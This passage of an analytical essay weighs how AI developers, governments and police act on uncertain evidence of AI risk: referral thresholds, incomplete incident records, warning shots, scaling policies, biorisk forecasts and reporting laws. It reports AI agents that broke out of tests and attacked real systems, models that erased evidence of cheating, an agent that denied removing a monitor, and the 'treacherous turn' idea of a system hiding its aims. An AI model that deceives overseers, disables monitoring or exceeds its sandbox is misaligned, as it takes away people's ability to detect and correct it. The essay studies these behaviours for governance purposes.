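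OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account today. The downside of a lower threshold depends on how many harmless users cross it. Suppose a service has 1 billion users and 50 of them will carry out a serious attack within a year. All the rates below are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Future attackers referred | Other users referred | Extra wrongful referrals per extra attacker |
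|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 100 (1 in 10 million) | – |
| Lower | 15 | 1,000 (1 in a million) | 90 |
| Low | 30 | 10,000 (1 in 100,000) | 600 |
| Very low | 40 | 100,000 (1 in 10,000) | 9,000 |

If the police can prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about, the first step down leads to 450 wrongful referrals for each attack prevented, the next to 3,000 and the last to 45,000. Many people would accept 450 brief, careful visits to prevent a school shooting. But if one visit in 10,000 ended in a death, making 45,000 visits to prevent one attack would result in four or five deaths.

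The people wrongly referred would include novelists, teenagers showing off and people frightened by their own violent thoughts. Some would stop confiding in the service, or in anyone, which would also remove the warning signs that referrals depend on. A two-step trigger could reduce this harm. Trained staff could first review the whole conversation, and a specialist outside the company could then check whether the user has access to weapons before officers visit. That check would require sharing private conversations on weak evidence, which is an intrusion even if no visit follows. The case supports a threshold somewhat below "credible and imminent", but one case judged in the knowledge that it ended in an attack can't establish how far below.

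### What incident records leave out

Incident records contain only the events that someone found. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in those missed runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Both searches also relied on AI to examine the records, so they may miss the same kinds of incidents.

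Warnings that were not followed by harm are also missing from the public record. The public knows about the flagged account in the Tumbler Ridge case because of the shooting, but hears little about flagged users who never hurt anyone. Investigators start from a harm and look back for warning signs, so they learn how often harmful cases gave a warning but not how often harmless ones did. Bayes' rule requires both rates to calculate the probability of harm given a warning.

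It is also unclear which total to use when calculating an incident rate. The three incidents Anthropic reported in July involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of those it had searched. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million of the records in the larger search. The first rate covers security tests that might have had internet access, while the second also covers much other work. Most incident reports give no total, so a rise in incidents could mean more dangerous systems, more use or a more thorough search. Many of the 2026 cases came to light between July and October because companies had started looking.

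Public databases have the same gaps. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the incidents to between April and July, which leaves out the January case that Anthropic disclosed about a week later. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh complains that the public is relying on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what is happening. A legal duty to report would help with incidents that companies know about, but not with undetected ones.

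### Whether warning shots will come, and what people will do about them

A *warning shot* is a visible failure, short of catastrophe, that alerts people to a larger danger. Anyone who wants to wait for confirmed evidence before taking drastic measures is counting on such failures to come before a catastrophe, to be recognisable and to leave time to respond.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that warnings might not come. An AI system with harmful goals that understood its situation would behave well while people could still stop it, and act against them only once they no longer could. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. The 2026 incidents are evidence against the simplest version of this worry, because capable systems misbehaved visibly while people could still shut them down. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. However, an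 incident becomes public only if someone detects it, so the record would look much the same if a few systems had hidden their behaviour successfully. OpenAI's models have sometimes tried to erase evidence of cheating, and one of its agents denied removing a monitor. These cases do not show a hidden long-term plan, but they weaken the assumption that more capable systems will keep misbehaving visibly.

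Even a visible failure may not settle what people believe. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, discusses a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works partly because everyone who hears it knows that reacting is acceptable, and he expects no equivalent signal for advanced AI.

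Anthropic's changing account of its incidents shows how hard it can be to recognise what went wrong. In July the company described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and was somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. Six weeks later it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers reran the newest model from points within the same test, it continued the attack most of the time, so it may have stopped by luck the first time. Anthropic had the records and was willing to publish, but its first account, which came out quickly, was too reassuring.

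People can also come to take repeated warnings less seriously. After an earlier OpenAI report on misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intend, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, "We have become numb to all this." He still praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model to build safeguards and for describing the problem in detail. People may act on the immediate fault but stop treating it as evidence of a deeper one.

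Sceptics also doubt that developers will act on a problem once they recognise it. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that catching a model trying to escape might not persuade its developer to withdraw it. Colleagues could explain away a single case, and withdrawing the model would be costly while competitors carried on.

The companies did more in 2026 than this argument might suggest. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin its own search within two days. Besides halting work on the model behind the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused training of Astra for two weeks and put a larger run on hold while it built new safeguards, according to an interview by the journalist Alex Heath that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the interview, "I think it is a good time to slow down."

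These steps are good evidence that a confirmed breach can interrupt development, at least for weeks. They are weaker evidence that such a response would be enough for a larger danger, because the companies chose the measures themselves and could end them when they wished. Most of Anthropic's paused work had restarted by the end of August. Some of the remedies were also specific to the last failure. Better isolation would prevent another escape from a test, but it would not stop a coding agent from switching off alerts inside the company's own systems.

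A simple model combines the three doubts. Suppose warning shots and catastrophes occur independently at constant average rates, with w warning shots for every catastrophe. Let r be the chance that people recognise a warning shot for what it is, and a the chance that they then do enough to prevent the catastrophe. The probability that an effective warning comes first is:

P = wra / (1 + wra)

With 20 warning shots per catastrophe, and r and a both at 50%, P is 83%. If r and a are both 20%, P falls to 44%. If they stay at 50% but concealment reduces warning shots to two per catastrophe, P is 33%. Nobody knows the true values, and the rates will change as AI systems do. But frequent warnings provide little protection if people usually misread them or do too little. Deciding in advance how to respond to a given kind of incident could raise both r and a, because staff would not have to agree afterwards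 on what it meant or whether to accept the downsides of stopping.

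## Forecasts and precautionary safeguards, checked against later evidence

An if-then commitment ties a company's safeguards to what a model can do, so they can take effect before any model has done harm. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea a year earlier, argued that people who disagree about the risk could accept the same commitment. People who expect the dangerous ability soon would expect safeguards soon, while anyone who thinks it will never arrive would expect the company to do little more than run tests.

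### How an if-then commitment works

The primer's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If a model has that ability, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

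Limit evals come closest to testing for this tripwire because they use a harmless laboratory task as difficult as the dangerous one, but they are slow and expensive. In 2024 developers mostly used much easier tests, such as written questions on biology. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be a good adviser, but a poor adviser could also do well. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly, or overrate it because it has memorised similar questions.

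Since the tests are easier than the real task, a model should pass them before it reaches the tripwire, and the developer can treat a pass as the trigger for building safeguards. The time between the model passing the test and reaching the tripwire has to cover the interval between tests plus the time it takes to build the safeguards. A company that tests every four months and needs six months to build a filter should pick a test that models pass at least ten months before they reach the tripwire. To do that, it has to forecast how quickly models get from passing the test to reaching the tripwire.

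Karnofsky would reserve tripwires for dangers that require difficult safeguards. Developers can apply quick and cheap safeguards as soon as a risk seems at all plausible. Responses to other dangers can wait until incidents occur. If AI made fraud easier, for example, banks would probably improve their detection after the first cases, before the losses became catastrophic.

### What the company frameworks promise

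OpenAI's original framework barred the company from deploying a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from further developing one whose risk remained above "high". The April 2025 revision kept two levels, requiring sufficient safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

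Google DeepMind's 2024 framework left more room for judgement. If a model reached a test threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests. The September 2025 version requires a safety case before the company externally releases a model that has reached a "critical capability level".

Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four thresholds:

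| If AI systems can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections against misuse and theft | A strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the few experts who could develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more kinds of request | The same argument for well-resourced groups |
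| Sabotage important work in which people rely on them heavily | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that they will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Security research, complete logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, and outside review | Strong arguments covering outside attackers, malicious staff and the models themselves |

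Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally, but it has promised to follow them in some cases where it is confident that other developers are doing the same.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Many readers still took the commitment as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

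The main justification was that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Some of the safeguards were also infeasible. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research organisation RAND that concluded that no company can currently protect a model's weights against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers.

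Anthropic had also learned that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy, had hoped for a threshold early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade governments. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) concludes that no single threshold can do both.

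A severe response can also distort the judgement that triggers it. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not believe Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. His account is credible because it goes against the company's interest. Removing the pause makes it easier to be honest about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but partly because crossing it has smaller consequences.

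The two sides disagree most about what a pause by one company would achieve. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal of serious risk and might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky expects that a pause based on ambiguous evidence would look like a false alarm. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reporting.

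That reporting consists of Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the overall danger from its models, and a Roadmap of safety goals, which the company grades itself and does not treat as binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one success, an automated system for attacking the company's own biological-weapons filters, which it completed almost three months early. The goal was to match or exceed what all the participants in its bug bounty programme could find, so the company at least had an outside standard to measure against, which makes it harder to grade generously.

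### How the forecasts have fared

Safety margins depend on forecasts, and those from one recent study can be checked. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

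Most of the participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, then found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched them. A company that scheduled its safeguards by the experts' forecasts would have introduced them at least five years late. Testing each new model would have allowed it to notice the capability in time.

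This error concerns when the ability would arrive, not how dangerous it would be. Nobody can check the risk estimates soon, because ten years without such an epidemic would hardly favour one estimate over the other. The chance of that happening is 86% if the annual risk is 1.5%, and 97% if it is 0.3%.

The estimates are still useful for deciding how much effort a safeguard is worth. An increase of 1.2 percentage points in the annual risk of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. If the experts overstated the increase tenfold, it would still mean at least 120. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, together with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, could bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

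An earlier study by the institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), examined which evidence would bring sceptics and worried experts closer together. Among its 22 participants, the worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after long discussions. They then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

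One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between the sceptics and the other participants was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, or one percentage point out of twenty. That average includes the case where the evaluator finds nothing, so a positive finding could move the sceptics further. Still, if intervention has to wait until evidence has produced agreement, it could easily be delayed past 2030. That supports Karnofsky's original argument for a promise that does not depend on agreement, though people would still have to agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold.

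### Three precautions taken without proof

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that includes filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, as well as stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not concluded that the model crossed the threshold for requiring these protections, but applied them because it could no longer rule that out.

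Some evidence supported the doubt. In one test, people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, participants who could use the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Better plans are early evidence of danger, but participants did not have to carry them out in a laboratory.

The filters sometimes block harmless work. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that a research version refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased computing costs by 23.7%. Some customers asked for exemptions, and staff across the company had to spend time on the filters. Karnofsky is unsure that this was worth all the effort, but thinks the policy led Anthropic to build much stronger protection than it otherwise would have. Anthropic judged the burdens reasonable.

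OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of "High" capability. It applied the "High" safeguards anyway, including automatic monitoring of conversations about biology. Legitimate researchers therefore faced closer checks and sometimes refusals, but the product was still available.

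In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone else, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. The jump in exploitation supports the restriction, because repairing known flaws is more urgent when attackers can exploit them more easily. If other developers stayed on the trend, the organisations with early access had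 perhaps seven months to prepare, and the general release, with its own safeguards, came less than a third of the way through that period. The uncertainty about finding flaws weakens the case somewhat, since the chosen organisations needed a model that was good at it.

The restriction also let Anthropic decide who could defend themselves first. A small software maker outside the programme had the same reason to look for flaws as a large company inside it. A short restriction limits this unfairness, but one that lasted for years would be much harder to justify.

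### What a later null result shows

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial that directly tested the worry behind the two biology precautions. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. The tasks together modelled a method for producing a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

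The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from AI, but weaker evidence against a moderate one, because only nine people finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance.

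The trial should still change people's minds somewhat. The completion figures fit "no effect" about 2.6 times as well as "AI doubles the success rate". If a company considered only those two possibilities and gave a doubling a 30% chance before the trial, it should lower that to about 14% afterwards. Under the threshold rule from decision theory, safeguards were worthwhile before the trial if the harm from wrongly omitting them was more than 2.3 times the harm from wrongly applying them. After the trial, that ratio has to exceed about 6. For a danger that could kill 100,000 people, many people would put the ratio far above 6.

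The null result therefore lowers the estimated risk without making the decision of May 2025 a mistake. The company had to decide on the evidence it had at the time, and the trial's results arrived nine months later. Waiting for them would have meant either keeping the model off the market until then or selling it without the safeguards. The precaution would have been a mistake if the earlier evidence had not supported it, or if a less burdensome measure would have given the same protection, but the trial did not test either possibility.

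The absence of an AI-assisted biological attack since then doesn't show whether the filters were needed either. That absence would be likely if the models were harmless, if the filters worked, or if nobody had tried an attack.

However, defenders of the safeguards can take this reasoning too far. Anthropic correctly observes that stronger models are available by the time laboratory studies end. But if a null result never counts because it concerns an old model, no trial could ever show that a safeguard is unnecessary. In its current policy, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 but doesn't specify a test result that would lead it to relax them. It would be better to specify one in advance, such as no meaningful benefit to novices in two successive trials large enough to detect a doubling. Anthropic could then start each new model with the safeguards and remove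 some of them if the evidence allowed.

### Thresholds that move or pass quietly

A company can also err in the other direction by redefining a threshold as its models approach it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated ASL-3, and excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the security standard had to stop. Karnofsky writes that some people had believed the standard would cover even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available. That may be right, but outsiders have little reason to trust a company's next standard if it lowers the current one a week before having to meet it.

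The threshold for automated AI research has changed more. Under the old policy, the next threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, at which point Anthropic would have had to present an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and the affirmative case, and kept only a later threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that the company had since updated this later threshold too.

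In the current definition, doubling means making two years' expected progress in one year. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled rate multiplies it by 81. The company must "observe or expect" this rate, and automation must plausibly account for much of the increase.

The August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. In the policy's own example, that would be about a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at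 METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. The gap is well within the measurement's uncertainty, so the answer depends heavily on who judges.

On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself.

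The threshold therefore worked as a predictive trigger, and there is a good argument for using one. As Zinner explains, by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards.

The drawback of acting on a forecast is that outsiders have trouble checking it. METR had extensive access to private data, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could speed up other developers, is plausible, but the redactions mean the public has to take much of the forecast on trust. Here Anthropic declared that it had reached a threshold, which is less suspicious than denying it, but a later forecast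 that the danger had passed would be just as hard to check.

The declaration obliged Anthropic to carry out the plans in its policy, such as the logs and the security research, but not to slow down. According to Karnofsky, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown at roughly this point, so Anthropic had removed that promise about nine months before it would probably have applied.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a halt to AI development "both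 infeasible and undesirable", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he argues that the industry needs to slow down enough to build the technology safely, and calls for laws to that end.

This is some evidence against Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, though six weeks may not count as significant and the company did not say its policy required the delay. The pause also followed a summer of confirmed break-ins by AI agents, so people might react differently to a pause based on ambiguous test results alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news. This suggests that investors did not expect a short delay to ruin the company, though one day's trading can have many causes.

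A voluntary pause can protect people as well as a promised one while it lasts, but outsiders cannot predict it and have no agreed standard for judging when it should end. Anthropic's policy no longer promises a pause, so it does not define what the company would have to show before resuming.

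## What laws and reporting rules wait for

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody else had the power to enforce it. Developers can't drop a legal duty as easily, and several governments now require them to report dangerous incidents. Most of these duties begin only after someone has suffered harm, which is late for a step as mild as filing a report. A needless report takes a few hours of staff time, so under the threshold rule from decision theory, a developer should report a danger even if it is probably a false alarm.

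### Reporting rules in California and the EU

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

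The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them | 15 days | Yes, death or injury |
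| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | 15 days | Yes |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model | 15 days | Yes, death or injury |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | 15 days | No |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | A breach, but no injury |
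| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes, except for some breaches of rights |

The EU and California rules differ most over stolen model weights. A developer that follows the EU code reports the theft within five days, while there may still be time to warn likely targets. In California, the theft becomes reportable only if somebody dies or is injured as a result.

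SB 53's deception trigger is the only one in California that can apply before any harm occurs. It covers only deception that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The harm must result from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

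When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the law shortens the deadline to 24 hours and requires the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority. But the shorter deadline applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. Except in cases of deception, it therefore helps only after some harm has occurred and more may follow.

Both laws do require some information earlier, and computing power determines who must provide it. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations. Computing power is a crude guide to what a model can do, but it is available before release and leaves evidence such as chips and electricity bills. Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities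 and follow their own safety frameworks, so in effect companies choose the early triggers and California sets only the late ones. These developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A violation can cost up to $1 million, but the law gives the state no power to stop a model.

The Hugging Face breach fell outside these triggers. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, now considers the gap a mistake. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a report within 72 hours when events such as a theft of model weights or a serious failure of controls raised the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

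Two years later, after the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards. California waited for confirmed incidents before strengthening its rules, and fortunately the first ones killed nobody.

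Other legislatures have chosen different triggers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws on advanced AI in New York and Illinois that also require incident reports. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would fix one gap in SB 53 by not requiring actual harm before an incident counts as critical. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft leaves out models that deceive their developers. That omission would remove the one trigger in SB 53 that already works before harm.

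### Bills that would act before release

Three bills before the US Congress would let the government block a dangerous model. None of them was law as of 4 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Condition for release | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The regulator approves the model | Independent organisations |
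| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The model meets government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary does not block it | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | Independent organisations |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require a licence, which keeps a model off the market until its developer has produced evidence of safety. Reporting laws, the more usual approach, let a model stay on the market unless evidence of danger turns up. Licensing prevents more false negatives, in which a dangerous model is treated as safe, but it also delays every safe model until it is approved.

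The SAFE draft goes further because its tests would also apply before a company uses a model internally, and the Hugging Face breach began during internal use. Its three sponsors, one of them a Republican, had published an outline two weeks earlier in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". These bounds are similar to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo analysed. They would limit the pace of development, so nobody would have to prove that a particular model is dangerous.

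The draft is weaker on timing. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Until those measures start, the government could halt a model but would lack most of the evidence it needs to decide when to do so.

Staffing also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a different framework, under which CAISI would have to test each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, for example because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model untested. If release required a licence, the same shortage would delay safe models, and officials would come under pressure to approve them without a proper review.

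Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it deems capable of catastrophic harm. The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach. "Capable of" is a predictive standard for one of the most drastic interventions, so much would depend on how officials had to establish that capability.

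A draft bill by Anthropic, leaked in October, would allow a model to be blocked only if at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Those figures resemble SB 53's, but here they describe harm that might happen. A law can reserve its strongest measures for very large dangers without waiting for the harm to occur. Safety advocates still objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

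### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Legislators have rarely checked whether their triggers would catch real incidents. Gomez and colleagues tried this with a framework of their own, which they built from AI laws and from reporting rules in health, finance and other fields. They considered 27 possible criteria and kept eight:

1. **Causation.** Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
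2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude this field, as many exclude military use?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. **Harm.** Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
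6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require several countries to work together?
7. **Irreversibility.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Has a narrow escape revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An incident goes straight to the top category, "escalate", which calls for international coordination, if it meets the third criterion or if its harm is severe and crosses borders. Lesser warning signs lead to an "alert", and the assessor discards everything else. For each of ten incidents, the researchers asked whether the framework would have escalated it, at which step and on what evidence. They then varied the facts to see what would change the answer.

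| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexual deepfakes of people without consent | Escalate |
| An online platform for AI agents leaves its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
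| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI does not report a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The framework worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI played a clear part. The exposed database was a useful test of the near-miss criterion. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens, but little harm had resulted, so a rule that counted only harm would not have covered it.

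The discarded cases are less reassuring. The ricin plot failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in it. If a model had helped, the third criterion would have required immediate escalation. Uncertainty about AI's role was thus treated the same as no role, and an assessor who waits for confirmation may miss the chance to intervene. The school shooting also failed the first criterion, because the chatbot was a possible source of warning but did not cause the attack. "Discard" here means only that no international response is needed, which is reasonable for that case, but a national rule with the same first step would miss a warning that the police might have used.

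The severity scores are also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the harm criterion caught the deepfakes and the psychological harm once the assessors had grouped individual cases together. The paper reports that neither incident reached level 4 in any single category, although both scored level 3 in several, and that the framework has no way to add up scores across categories. Another team applying the written rules strictly might not have escalated either incident.

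The ten-incident test by Gomez and colleagues is better evidence of how reporting rules fail than of how often they fail. They acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might judge them differently, and they recommend exercises with a wider range of participants. Two of the Russian cases also share an entry in the AI Incident Database, so the ten are not entirely separate. Even if they were a random sample and the framework had handled all ten correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The test also cannot give a false-alarm rate, because it included almost none of the minor malfunctions that a working system would have to sort through daily.

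### How incidents slip through the rules

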